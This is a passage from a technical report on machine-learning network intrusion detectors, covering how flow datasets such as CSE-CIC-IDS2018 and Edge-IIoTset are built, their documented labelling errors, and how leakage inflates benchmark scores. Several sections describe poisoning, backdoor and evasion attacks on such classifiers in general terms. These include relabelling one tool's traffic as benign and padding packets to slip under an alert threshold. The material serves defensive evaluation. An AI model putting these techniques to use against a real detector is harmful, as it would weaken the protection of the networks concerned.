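# Machine-learning network intrusion detectors: how poisoned and skewed training data affect them, and what benchmark scores show

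## How a network intrusion detector is trained and tested

A network intrusion detector is software that examines traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it appears to be an attack. Older detectors compare traffic with hand-written rules. Machine-learning detectors are classifiers that learn from a large collection of labelled examples how attack traffic differs from ordinary traffic, then use those differences to classify new traffic. The quality of the examples limits how well such a detector works. An attacker may have tampered with them, or they may contain accidental errors or come from a network quite unlike the one that needs protection.

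Most research on intrusion detection now involves machine learning, but practitioners have been slower to adopt it. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, reports that only a fraction of working security teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, lists network traffic analysis among defenders' uses of AI tools.

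### From packets to a prediction

Computers exchange data in small units called packets. Suppose someone tries to log in to a file server over FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, with the user name "admin" and the password "123456", and the server refuses the login. The person's computer sends five packets: one to open the connection, one to acknowledge the server's reply, one with the user name, one with the password and one to close the connection. The server sends four: a reply to the opening packet, a greeting, a request for the password and the refusal. The exchange takes two seconds.

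Most detectors in the research literature process flows, which a tool produces from these packets. Each flow is a summary record of one exchange between two machines. The best-known tool is CICFlowMeter, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Applications* page describes as a generator of two-way flows. The first packet determines which direction counts as forward, and the tool computes more than 80 statistics, many separately for each direction. A flow over TCP, the protocol that carries FTP, usually ends when one side closes the connection. UDP has no closing step, so the tool ends a UDP flow after a set time.

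CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a large public benchmark, consists of flows that CICFlowMeter produced. The research group fkie-cad reproduces the column names of one of its files in an online catalogue of datasets, and with those names part of the invented login looks like this:

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Dst Port | 21 | port on the server, here the usual one for FTP |
| Protocol | 6 | code number for TCP |
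| Flow Duration | 2 seconds | time from first packet to last |
| Tot Fwd Pkts | 5 | packets from visitor to server |
| Tot Bwd Pkts | 4 | packets from server to visitor |
| TotLen Fwd Pkts | 25 | bytes of content sent to the server |
| TotLen Bwd Pkts | 48 | bytes of content sent back |
| Fwd Pkt Len Max | 13 | longest forward packet (the password) |
| Fwd Pkt Len Mean | 5 | 25 bytes over 5 packets |

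Each column is a feature, and the row of numbers is the flow's feature vector, usually written x. The data is cleaned before training. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) deleted the features based on IP addresses and removed missing and infinite values. When reproducing earlier studies, Campos also rescaled each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without rescaling, some models would give a feature more influence just because its unit produces large numbers.

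The flow also needs a label, y, such as "benign" or "FTP password guessing". This label has to come from outside the table, because the record no longer contains the password, and an employee who mistypes a password produces nearly the same nine packets as an attack tool on its first guess. Most public datasets contain traffic that researchers generated in a laboratory, where they know which machine ran which attack and when. Labeling traffic from a real network is much harder. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that even experts struggle to verify labels, that detection tools contradict one another, and that an infected machine also keeps sending legitimate traffic.

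Training then means finding a function f whose output f(x) matches y on as many of the labelled flows as possible. Once in use, the detector scores every new flow and sends an alert if the score is above a threshold set by the operator. If the FTP login scores 0.93, it triggers an alert with the threshold at 0.5 but not at 0.95.

### Written rules and learned classifiers

Snort and Suricata, two widely used detectors, rely on signatures, which are written descriptions of known attacks. A signature for password guessing might match the text of the server's refusal and raise an alert when one address receives twenty refusals in a minute. Such rules are accurate, as Campos notes, but somebody has to know the attack before writing the rule, and the rules need frequent updates. An anomaly detector instead models normal traffic and flags whatever deviates from it, so it also raises false alarms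 for traffic that is rare but harmless. Supervised classifiers, which are trained on flows labelled as normal or attack, are the most common type in the benchmark literature, where four models recur.

- **Logistic regression** computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where training sets the weights w and the offset b.
- **A random forest** is a large group of decision trees, each grown on a random portion of the training data, whose votes decide the label.
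- **Gradient boosting** grows its trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left; XGBoost is a popular implementation.
- **A neural network** passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

Researchers also tend to use these models in poisoning experiments. *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), for instance, compares all four after retraining them on corrupted data.

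The usual argument for learned classifiers over signatures is that they may recognise attacks nobody has described yet. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested this on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. Detectors caught 99.9 to 100% of attacks from families in their training data. When a family was left out of training, the random forest caught 83.3% of its attacks on average, XGBoost 71.0% and a neural network 28.5%. So the advantage over signatures exists, at least for the tree models, but it is much smaller than the scores on familiar attacks suggest and depends heavily on the model.

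### Training set, test set and confusion matrix

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers fit it on a training set and measure its performance on a separate test set whose labels were not used in training. Campos found that many studies use a fixed split, with 70 or 80% of the flows for training and the rest for testing. Another common method is ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and uses each part once as the test set while training on the other nine.

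Both methods assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are unrelated to each other and that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Goldschmidt and Chudá explain that network traffic fits this assumption badly because networks change as people add devices and applications, attackers change their methods on purpose, and the same attack can leave different traces on two different networks. The examples are also not independent, since a password-guessing tool may produce thousands of almost identical flows in an afternoon, and a random split will put some of them in the training set and some in the test set.

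The result of a test is a confusion matrix, a table that sets true labels against predicted ones. Take an example that Goldschmidt and Chudá use, with one attack for every 100 benign flows and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows. On 10,100 flows it gives:

| | Predicted attack | Predicted benign |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** (100 flows) | 99 true positives | 1 false negative |
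| **Benign** (10,000 flows) | 100 false positives | 9,900 true negatives |

The detector classifies 9,999 of 10,100 flows correctly, an accuracy of 99%, but 100 of its 199 alarms are false. A program that never raised an alarm would classify all 10,000 benign flows correctly and have a slightly higher accuracy.

That table is for a binary detector, which only separates attacks from benign traffic. A multiclass detector also identifies the type of attack, so the operator knows how to respond. Its table has a row and a column for every type, and its task is harder. Campos trained random forests on UNSW-NB15, a 2015 benchmark with nine attack types, and tested them on attack campaigns that were absent from the training data. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of each class that the model classifies correctly, was 99.3% for the binary version and 38.2% for the multiclass one. The multiclass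 version was consistently right only on benign flows and one broad attack class, and it misclassified many denial-of-service flows as software exploits.

A third arrangement is to train a separate binary model for each attack type. With this arrangement, Campos's XGBoost models caught 68.4% of the distributed denial-of-service (many machines flooding one target) flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, up from 0.2%. However, about half of the new model's alarms were false, and an operator would have to run a model for each attack type.

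### Training across several sites

Organisations are often unwilling to share traffic records, which can reveal addresses and message contents. Federated learning lets them train a common detector without doing so. In each round a central server sends the current model to the participating sites, called clients. Client k trains it on its own n_k flows and returns the resulting weights w_k, and the server combines what it receives:

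w = Σ_k (n_k / n) w_k, where n = Σ_k n_k.

If three clients hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 flows, the server multiplies their weights by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively and adds the results to get the new model w. It then sends w to the clients, and the next round begins. This averaging suits models that consist of a fixed list of numbers, such as logistic regression and neural networks, but random forests have to be merged another way. The server never inspects the flows and ordinarily accepts the count n_k that each client reports, so the scheme depends on the clients' honesty as well as the quality of their data.

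### Poisoned, mislabelled and skewed data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters the traffic sent to a model that has already been trained, perhaps by padding the packets of the FTP login or slowing down the guesses until the flow's score drops below the threshold. The standard vocabulary for both attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, that concentrates on agentic systems, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. The 2025 edition deals at length with classifiers of the kind used on network flows, and it sorts data poisoning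 by the attacker's goal.

**Availability poisoning** degrades a model indiscriminately until it is unusable. The simplest method is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels of training records but not their features. The attack may require a large share of poisoned records, and Vassilev and colleagues add that the damage usually shows up in ordinary performance measures. In the first known poisoning attack, an availability attack from 2006, researchers used fake suspicious flows to mislead a program that automatically generated signatures for computer worms. Using signatures therefore does not in itself prevent poisoning if a program derives them from traffic that an attacker can influence.

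**Targeted poisoning** changes the model's answer for a small number of chosen inputs. Label flipping is a technique that can serve this aim too. For example, someone who relabels only one tool's FTP password guesses as benign may get that tool past the detector while every other attack still raises an alert. A related variant targets a whole subgroup of records that share certain feature values.

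In **backdoor poisoning**, the attacker teaches the model a hidden rule by adding a pattern, called the trigger, to some training records and giving those records a label of the attacker's choice. The trained model then assigns that label to any input containing the trigger. In the first demonstration, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on a photograph. In a network flow, it could be an unusual packet length. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs during use. This requirement is a weak obstacle in intrusion detection, because attackers compose their own traffic.

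Two more terms describe what the attacker controls, whatever the aim. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can submit examples but cannot control their labels, which is realistic where an outside service does the labelling. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the model's parameters directly, as a dishonest client can in federated learning.

Training data can also be bad without an attacker. A labelling script with the wrong start time may mark the first hour of password guessing as benign. Each mislabelled record can be identical to one whose label an attacker flipped, but an attacker can choose the records where an error does the most damage. Data can also be skewed, with some classes far more common than others, even if every label is correct. *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 1,935,399 benign flows and 173 web attacks,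 a ratio of more than 11,000 to one. A detector that missed all 173 and got everything else right would still have an accuracy of 99.99%. Skew can also occur between sites, as when one client in a federation receives mostly password guessing and another mostly floods.

Testing a detector on held-out data offers limited protection against poisoned or skewed training data, because the test set normally comes from the same collection as the training set. If someone corrupts the labels before the data are split, the test labels are wrong too, and a model that reproduces the errors scores higher. A backdoor has no effect on test flows that lack its trigger, and any type of attack missing from the collection is also missing from the test. Published scores near 99% are common on the standard benchmarks, and this report examines what they show about a detector whose training data may be corrupt or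 unrepresentative.

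## What CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and Edge-IIoTset contain, and their known errors

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains records of flows from a laboratory imitation of a mid-sized organisation's office network. Edge-IIoTset contains records of single packets from a laboratory imitation of industrial sensors and the computers behind them. Independent audits of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 have found many labels and features that do not match the captured packets.

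### An imitation office in Amazon's cloud

Canada's Communications Security Establishment, an intelligence agency, built CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. The institute's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes the victim as an invented company on Amazon's cloud platform, with 420 workstations and 30 servers spread over five departments and a server room. The attacker had another 50 machines.

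The company had no employees, so a program generated the benign traffic from "B-profiles", which are statistical summaries of the packet sizes, packets per flow and request timing of a group of human users. Most of this traffic is web browsing, with some email, file transfer and remote login. "M-profiles" are written attack scenarios that a person or a script can carry out.

The Institute's schedule lists 22 attack windows, totalling about 21 hours, on ten dates between 14 February and 2 March 2018. They cover password guessing over FTP and SSH (a protocol for remote login), several denial-of-service tools that each exhaust a web server from one machine, distributed floods, and attacks on a deliberately vulnerable website. In the infiltration scenario, a victim opens a malicious file, and the intruder then scans the internal network from the victim's computer. In the botnet scenario, ten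 infected machines receive commands from the attacker, who requests screenshots every 400 seconds. The schedule lists only 14 of the 450 company machines as victims, and every attack on the first four dates targets the same web server.

The Institute says the dataset includes an attack using Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that leaks a server's memory, but no such attack appears in the schedule or the files' labels. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (Bönninghausen, Uetz and Henze, 2024), the paper behind fkie-cad's catalogue, gives the running time as about five days, which does not match the dataset's ten dates.

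CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains the captured packets, the machines' event logs and ten tables of flows. Most researchers use only the tables, which hold 16,232,943 labelled flows, 17% of them attacks. The right-hand column below gives the counts from the corrected release in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022). The corrected release also sets aside 306,237 flows as attacks that were only attempted.

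| Label | Original files | Corrected release |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 13,484,708 | 59,353,486 |
| Distributed flood, HOIC tool | 686,012 | 1,082,293 |
| Distributed flood, LOIC tool over HTTP | 576,191 | 289,328 |
| Denial of service, Hulk | 461,912 | 1,803,160 |
| Botnet | 286,191 | 142,921 |
| FTP password guessing | 193,360 | 0 |
| SSH password guessing | 187,589 | 94,197 |
| Infiltration | 161,934 | 89,663 |
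| Denial of service, SlowHTTPTest | 139,890 | 0 |
| Denial of service, GoldenEye | 41,508 | 22,560 |
| Denial of service, Slowloris | 10,990 | 8,490 |
| Distributed flood, LOIC tool over UDP | 1,730 | 2,527 |
| Web password guessing | 611 | 131 |
| Cross-site scripting | 230 | 113 |
| SQL injection | 87 | 39 |

(Cross-site scripting plants hostile code in a web page that other people will open; SQL injection smuggles database commands into a web form.)

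The two columns differ so much partly because the original tables are incomplete. Seven of the ten have exactly 1,048,575 rows, the most an Excel sheet can hold below a header row, so a spreadsheet program probably cut them off. Truncation would also explain why the Hulk and HOIC counts are higher in the corrected release, since both attacks fall on dates with a truncated table.

The number of flows also depends on the software that counts them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NF-CSE-CIC-IDS2018-v2* describes a version of the same captures in the NetFlow format, with 18,893,708 flows. York University's version, *Large-Scale Intrusion Detection Dataset (BCCC-CSE-CIC-IDS2018)*, has 46 million. Detectors in two papers may therefore have been trained on quite different records even if both papers name CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

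### One connection, two flows

In the refused FTP login, the visitor's fifth packet starts closing the connection. It carries a TCP flag called FIN, which means only that its sender has finished sending. The server must still send its own FIN, which the visitor's machine acknowledges. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, read the source code of CICFlowMeter and found that it ends the flow at the first FIN. The remaining packets become a second flow with the same label, so one refused login yields two training examples of "FTP password guessing". The second example is just the ordinary end of a connection, with no content.

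Engelen and colleagues call these leftovers "TCP appendices". They found that appendices made up 25.9% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017, a smaller dataset that the Institute had made a year earlier with the same tool. They confirmed that the 2018 data has the same defect but did not measure how common it is there. As a rough indication, SSH password guessing, botnet traffic and the LOIC flood over HTTP each shrink to almost exactly half in the corrected release (see the table above), as they would if the tool had counted nearly every connection twice.

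The tool had two related faults. It ignored RST, the flag a machine sends to abort a connection, so a flow could continue past its real end. It could also record a flow backwards, with source and destination swapped, when an appendix had timed out just before it. Because the labelling rule identified attack flows by the attacker's address in the source field, some reversed attack flows were labelled benign.

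Up to half of the examples in an attack class are appendices, which contain nothing hostile. A model can still learn to recognise them because different attack tools produce slightly different header sizes. This raises its test score without helping it detect attacks.

### Labels from a timetable

The Institute labelled each flow by comparing its addresses, ports and protocol with the attack schedule. Individual packets have no labels, and *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) lists the dataset among those labelled only by flow. Anyone who recomputes the flows must also rebuild the labels, but Bönninghausen and colleagues note that the original labelling logic is not transparently documented. Engelen and colleagues had to adjust the published attack times for the 2017 data before they could reproduce its published labels.

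A rule of this kind takes account of who exchanged packets and when, but ignores what the packets contained. Every connection from the attacker's machine to the victim during an attack window becomes an attack, even if nothing passed over it. Engelen and colleagues therefore repaired the split connections in CIC-IDS2017 and then looked for attack flows without any data in the forward direction. They renamed these "attempted". The share varies enormously between classes:

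| Attack class, CIC-IDS2017 | Flows after repair | No forward data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 679 | 652 | 96% |
| Web password guessing | 1,365 | 1,214 | 89% |
| Botnet | 2,208 | 1,470 | 67% |
| SlowHTTPTest | 5,109 | 3,367 | 66% |
| Infiltration | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Slowloris | 5,707 | 1,706 | 30% |
| GoldenEye | 7,647 | 80 | 1% |
| Hulk | 159,048 | 579 | 0.4% |
| FTP password guessing | 3,984 | 11 | 0.3% |

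The causes also differ between attacks. The botnet's controller rejected two out of three connections from the infected machines. The web attack scripts packed many attempts into a few connections and left the others empty. Slowloris and SlowHTTPTest seem to have taken the server down, so it could no longer answer.

Whether all of these count as labelling errors is debatable. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector which examines one flow at a time cannot distinguish an attacker's empty connection from anybody else's, so the attack label only hinders detection. Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, accepts that detecting failed attacks is a reasonable aim but wants them labelled as failures. An operator may well want an alert for a burst of refused connections, but a "cross-site scripting" label is harder to defend on a flow that contained no script.

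Other errors are less open to argument. In 2024, Flood, Engelen and David Aspinall published an audit of seven datasets, which Flood later included in his thesis. They grouped the flows of each attack class by bytes sent, bytes returned and destination port, then checked an example from each group against the captured packets. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, they found entire stages of the Infiltration attack labelled "benign" and duplicated benign flows labelled as Infiltration. A model trained on these labels learns to treat some harmless traffic as hostile and some of the intrusion as normal.

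Flood also estimated the share of wrong labels automatically. He compared each attack flow with the four flows whose features were most similar, and flagged it if at least half of them belonged to another class. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this method flagged 65% of Infiltration flows, 56% of SlowHTTPTest, 21% each of web password guessing and SQL injection, 16% of the LOIC flood over UDP, 5% of cross-site scripting, and no flows in the remaining attack classes. A separate check found that 32% of Infiltration flows went to ports used by ordinary background services, such as domain-name lookup.

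These percentages are not measured error rates. They include correctly labelled attacks that resemble benign traffic, and they omit classes whose labels are all wrong in the same way, because the flows in such a class resemble each other. FTP password guessing, for example, scores 0%, but the corrected release keeps none of its flows as completed attacks.

### Attacks that did not work

The FTP attack never got as far as sending a password. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that the traffic under this label consists only of SYN and RST packets, meaning that the attacker's machine requested a connection and the server refused. Flood traced the cause to a closed port. These flows therefore look nothing like the nine-packet login.

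The SlowHTTPTest traffic has the same fault. This tool should open web connections and keep them busy with slow, incomplete requests, but the capture again contains only connection requests and refusals. Flood's similarity check found that this traffic overlaps with the FTP class, so a multiclass detector cannot reliably tell the two apart. The two labels cover 333,250 flows, about one in eight of all attack flows in the original files.

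NetSentry replaced both classes with 4,050 flows from its own FTP password-guessing attack, but still calls the merged data CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The repair was sensible, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of studies that kept the original flows.

Some other attacks ran but did not do what their names suggest. In the 2017 data, the Hulk tool should have kept each connection to the web server open for about two minutes. Engelen and colleagues found that the version used set each request to close the connection after the server replied, and they do not think the Hulk class can serve its purpose. In the 2018 data, Flood reports that the cross-site scripting attack targeted a secured service. He also found very little variety within classes, because the attacker usually ran one tool with fixed settings against one target. A detector may learn those settings and fail to detect the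 same tool when it runs with different ones.

### Repeated columns and repeated records

Some of CICFlowMeter's 80 or so features add no information. In the 2018 tables, the count of forward packets per "subflow" repeats the total count of forward packets, and the average forward segment size repeats the average forward packet length. Six columns about bulk transfers contain only zeros. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity also documents some columns incorrectly. It describes the column for backward header bytes as measuring the forward direction, and the variance of packet length as a "minimum inter-arrival time".

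Repeated columns do little harm to a random forest's predictions, but they split a feature's apparent importance among its copies. A method based on distances between records counts a repeated column twice.

Repeated records matter more, because each copy adds weight to the same example. One accidental source is a capture file from 2 March 2018 with "Copy" in its name, which contains the previous day's traffic and would produce duplicate flows. In *CNS2022 Code* (2022), the repository for their corrected release, Liu and colleagues tell users to delete this file. The original tables also include 59 rows that repeat the column headings among the data.

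Other duplicates occur naturally in automated attacks. A port scan sends the same tiny probe to thousands of ports, so most of its flows are identical. Engelen and colleagues counted 159,023 port-scan flows in their corrected CIC-IDS2017. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, which also started from a corrected release of the 2017 data, had only 7,695 after removing exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels. The botnet counts barely differed, at 738 and 736 flows respectively. Keeping every port-scan flow reflects how scans look on a network, but a model can learn far less from them than a count of 159,023 suggests.

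### What the corrected releases changed

Engelen and colleagues modified CICFlowMeter so that a connection ends when both sides have closed it or one side aborts it. They then regenerated the 2017 flows from the original packets and added the "attempted" labels. Altogether they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the dataset.

Liu and colleagues extended this work to CSE-CIC-IDS2018. To follow their instructions, a user removes the copied file, repairs the damaged captures, puts the packets back in time order and runs the modified tool on one day of traffic at a time. A script then assigns the labels. A second script in the repository applies the original labelling logic to the corrected flows, which let them measure the effect of wrong labels alone because everything else stays the same.

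For the version mentioned above, York University's team instead wrote a new flow tool that computes 300 features, and labelled denial-of-service attacks by the attacker's address rather than by time. In *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) still found anomalies in refined versions of the 2017 set.

Researchers have been slow to switch to corrected data. Flood reviewed 38 papers, most of them from leading security conferences, that relied on seven common datasets. Almost all used mislabelled or unclear data, and none mentioned that some attacks had failed. Many of these papers predate the corrections, but researchers still use the uncorrected data. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) praises the realism of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and recommends the Institute's raw release for strict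 reproducibility, since copies on the data-sharing site Kaggle may have been cleaned to different degrees. Using the raw release makes an experiment easier to repeat exactly, but it also keeps the errors in the data.

### Edge-IIoTset and its seven layers

*Edge-IIoTset* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset for the industrial internet of things, in which sensors and machines report over a network. The dataset is intended for both centralised and federated training. The testbed has seven layers, from the sensors through nearby edge and fog computers to a cloud service, with a blockchain and two layers of software-controlled networking in between. The sensors measure properties such as temperature, water level, soil moisture, acidity and heart rate, and many send their readings over MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol.

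The team ran 14 attacks against this network, in five groups: floods, information gathering, interception of traffic between two machines, injection and malware. They kept 61 of 1,176 candidate features. Most are fields from a packet's headers, such as its TCP flags, its sequence number or the MQTT topic, so each record describes one packet rather than a whole exchange. CICFlowMeter's splitting errors therefore cannot occur here. But a single packet carries little context, so one connection request from a flood can look just like one from a legitimate client.

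The full collection has 20,952,648 records, of which 11,223,940 are normal. Most studies use one of two files selected from it, a large one meant for neural networks and a small one for other models. The middle column below shows what remains of the large file after the cleaning steps the dataset's creators recommend.

| Label | Large file | Large file, cleaned | Small file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,615,643 | 1,363,998 | 24,301 |
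| UDP flood | 121,568 | 121,567 | 14,498 |
| ICMP flood | 116,436 | 67,939 | 14,090 |
| SQL injection | 51,203 | 50,826 | 10,311 |
| Password cracking | 50,153 | 49,933 | 9,989 |
| Vulnerability scan | 50,110 | 50,026 | 10,076 |
| TCP flood | 50,062 | 50,062 | 10,247 |
| HTTP flood | 49,911 | 48,544 | 10,561 |
| Malicious upload | 37,634 | 36,807 | 10,269 |
| Backdoor malware | 24,862 | 24,026 | 10,195 |
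| Port scan | 22,564 | 19,977 | 10,071 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15,915 | 15,066 | 10,052 |
| Ransomware | 10,925 | 9,689 | 10,925 |
| Interception | 1,214 | 358 | 1,214 |
| Fingerprinting | 1,001 | 853 | 1,001 |
| **Total** | 2,219,201 | 1,909,671 | 157,800 |

("Backdoor" here means malware that gives an intruder remote access, not a hidden rule in a model.)

Normal traffic makes up 73% of the large Edge-IIoTset file and 15% of the small one, where most attack classes have been cut to about 10,000 records each. The choice of file therefore changes the detection problem considerably. Neither proportion measures how often attacks occur in a real factory.

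The recommended cleaning first deletes 15 columns, including the time, network addresses, ports and packet contents, several of which would identify the attacking machine or the moment of the attack. It then removes incomplete and duplicate records, which make up 14% of the rows in the large file and about 70% of those in the interception class. Without this step, a detector trains on many repeated packets. The TCP flood class loses no rows, presumably because its packets differ in fields such as sequence numbers and checksums, so a class without exact duplicates can still have little variety.

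In Ferrag and colleagues' baseline tests, telling attacks apart was evidently much harder than detecting them. A neural network reached 99.99% accuracy at separating attacks from normal traffic, 96.01% with six classes and 94.67% with all fifteen. A random forest reached 80.83% on the fifteen-class task.

Edge-IIoTset has had less outside scrutiny than the CIC data. Flood's audit of seven datasets does not include it, and fkie-cad's catalogue leaves out the internet of things altogether. Flood did examine two other datasets from similar testbeds and found familiar problems. In ToN_IoT, 55% of the working denial-of-service flows were ordinary domain-name lookups labelled as attacks, and the backdoor attack went to a closed port. In Bot-IoT, machines had to resend more than 34% of TCP packets, against a usual maximum of about 3%, which made the traffic look more varied than the attacks were.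 These findings don't prove that Edge-IIoTset has the same faults, but they suggest checking first whether background packets in each attack's capture file carry the attack label and whether the targets responded.

### Poisoning data that is already corrupt

Most poisoning experiments take a public dataset, assume its labels are correct and flip a chosen percentage of them. The original CIC files already contain accidental label errors, concentrated in a few classes. These errors affect training just as flipped labels do, so experiments on these files start above 0% corruption.

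Existing label errors can distort a poisoning experiment, as the botnet class of CIC-IDS2017 shows. By Engelen and colleagues' standard, 1,470 of its 2,208 repaired flows contain no botnet activity, and their own tests counted such flows as benign. Suppose a researcher relabels a random 10% of the class, or 221 flows, as benign. On average, this corrects 147 labels and makes 74 wrong, so the number of wrong labels falls from 1,470 to 1,397. The researcher would report a poisoning rate of 10% and, if the detector's performance stayed stable, might conclude that the model resists poisoning.

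A corrected release reduces this problem, but the data's other limits are harder to fix. Neither dataset records people at work. The office traffic comes from programs that imitate statistical summaries of users' behaviour, and the industrial traffic comes from a laboratory. Goldschmidt and Chudá warn that such testbeds tend to oversimplify network conditions. The attacks are also getting old. The office data dates from early 2018 and includes victim machines running Windows Vista, while the industrial data is from 2022 at the latest. A benchmark has to stay fixed for results to be comparable, so it becomes less representative of current networks every year.

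Neither dataset includes records that a real attacker planted to mislead a detector. Researchers have to create the poisoned data themselves, deciding which labels to change, how many to change, and how much the simulated attacker knows about the model. The closest thing to a documented set of accidental label errors comes from running Liu and colleagues' two labelling scripts on the same CSE-CIC-IDS2018 flows and comparing the results.

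## How random splits and shortcut features inflate test scores

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches a model during training and inflates its test score. In intrusion detection, the usual cause is a random split, which puts closely related flows in both the training set and the test set. Shortcut features, which predict the label only because of how researchers recorded the dataset, can also inflate a score. For example, a machine's address is a shortcut feature if that machine ran all the attacks in the dataset.

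Both problems have been known for years. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* traces the warnings back to Sommer and Paxson, who explained in 2010 why machine learning struggles to find novel attacks in network traffic, and to Arp and colleagues, who catalogued common pitfalls in security research in 2022. More recent experiments measure how much these problems affect test scores.

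### One campaign on both sides of the split

If a password-guessing script produces a thousand nearly identical flows, a random 70/30 split puts about 700 of them in the training set and 300 in the test set. A model can classify the 300 correctly either by learning what password guessing looks like or by storing the 700 and looking for the closest match, and you can't tell from the test score which it did.

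In a random split, a test flow from even a small group of similar flows will probably have a near-copy in the training set. If a group has m flows and each goes to the training set with probability p, the chance that a test flow has no near-copy there is (1 − p)^(m − 1). With p = 0.7, that chance is 30% for a group of two and 0.8% for a group of five.

The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps all flows from one attack campaign or capture file together in either the training data or the test data. Papers that guard against other kinds of leakage often omit it. In *ST-GAT*, Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe their evaluation on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as leakage-free. Their detector classifies non-overlapping windows of 20 consecutive flows, and they computed feature scaling from the training data alone. Both choices prevent leakage. But they split the windows to preserve class proportions,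 without grouping them by campaign, so windows from one campaign could end up in both training and test data.

The model reached a macro-F1 of 96.65%. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks caught), and macro-F1 averages it over the classes. In its best run, the model had a perfect F1 on FTP password guessing and 98.4% on SlowHTTPTest. Both classes consist of refused connection requests in the original files, so the model may have learned to tell two recording sessions apart.

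*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same gap but acknowledges it. The paper warns that random cross-validation inflates performance by putting flows from the same campaign in both the training and test sets.

### Duplicates and synthetic records

Exact duplicates are the easiest form of leakage to detect. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) found that 54.8% of 46.8 million valid records in an internet-of-things dataset repeated another record's features. A simple precaution is to compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each feature vector and put all records with the same hash in either the training set or the test set. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) did this for 2.5 million flows and confirmed that no feature vector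 appeared in both sets. Hashing misses near-duplicates, however, and the paper notes that related flows from the same session may still be split between the two sets.

The number of duplicates depends on which columns a study keeps. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, counted only 814 duplicates among the 157,800 records of the small Edge-IIoTset file. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, used the large file. After they limited the attacks to floods and the columns to 20, 99.8% of the test records had the same features as some training record. They had good reason to drop columns such as sequence numbers, which can reveal the label, but packets that differ only in those columns become identical. They drew no conclusions from their near-perfect score on this dataset.

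When records repeat this much, a complex model can score only slightly higher than a simple one. In *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025), a simple baseline reached 99.84% accuracy on CIC-IDS2017. No model could have exceeded 99.97%, because some records with identical features have different labels. The baseline also came within 0.15 percentage points of the maximum on Edge-IIoTset.

Researchers sometimes add to the problem when they try to compensate for rare attacks. A popular method called SMOTE creates extra examples by interpolation. It takes a rare record x_a, picks a similar record x_b of the same class, and creates

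x_new = x_a + λ(x_b − x_a), with λ between 0 and 1.

If oversampling happens before the split, x_a may go to the test set while x_new goes to the training set. The model then trains on a point computed partly from a test record. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes more than 20 medical studies that had reported near-perfect prediction of preterm birth. Their scores fell sharply once the data were split before oversampling.

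The safe order is to split the data first and oversample only the training part. Another option is to give errors on rare classes more weight, which creates no new records. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a benchmark on customers who cancel their contracts, applied both methods before the split and found inflated scores only with SMOTE. Published papers do not always report the order. Parkar and colleagues point to a paper that reports 99.80% accuracy for a detector on CIC-IDS2017 but does not state whether the oversampling came before or after the split.

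### Holding out whole campaigns

Campos first reproduced the near-perfect results in the literature, then repeated the test with whole campaigns held out. For the reproduction, he shuffled the flows of CIC-IDS2017 and trained four standard models with mostly default settings. The random forest had a binary F1 of 0.997 with a 70/30 split, the same as in the study he was replicating, and 0.999 with ten-fold cross-validation.

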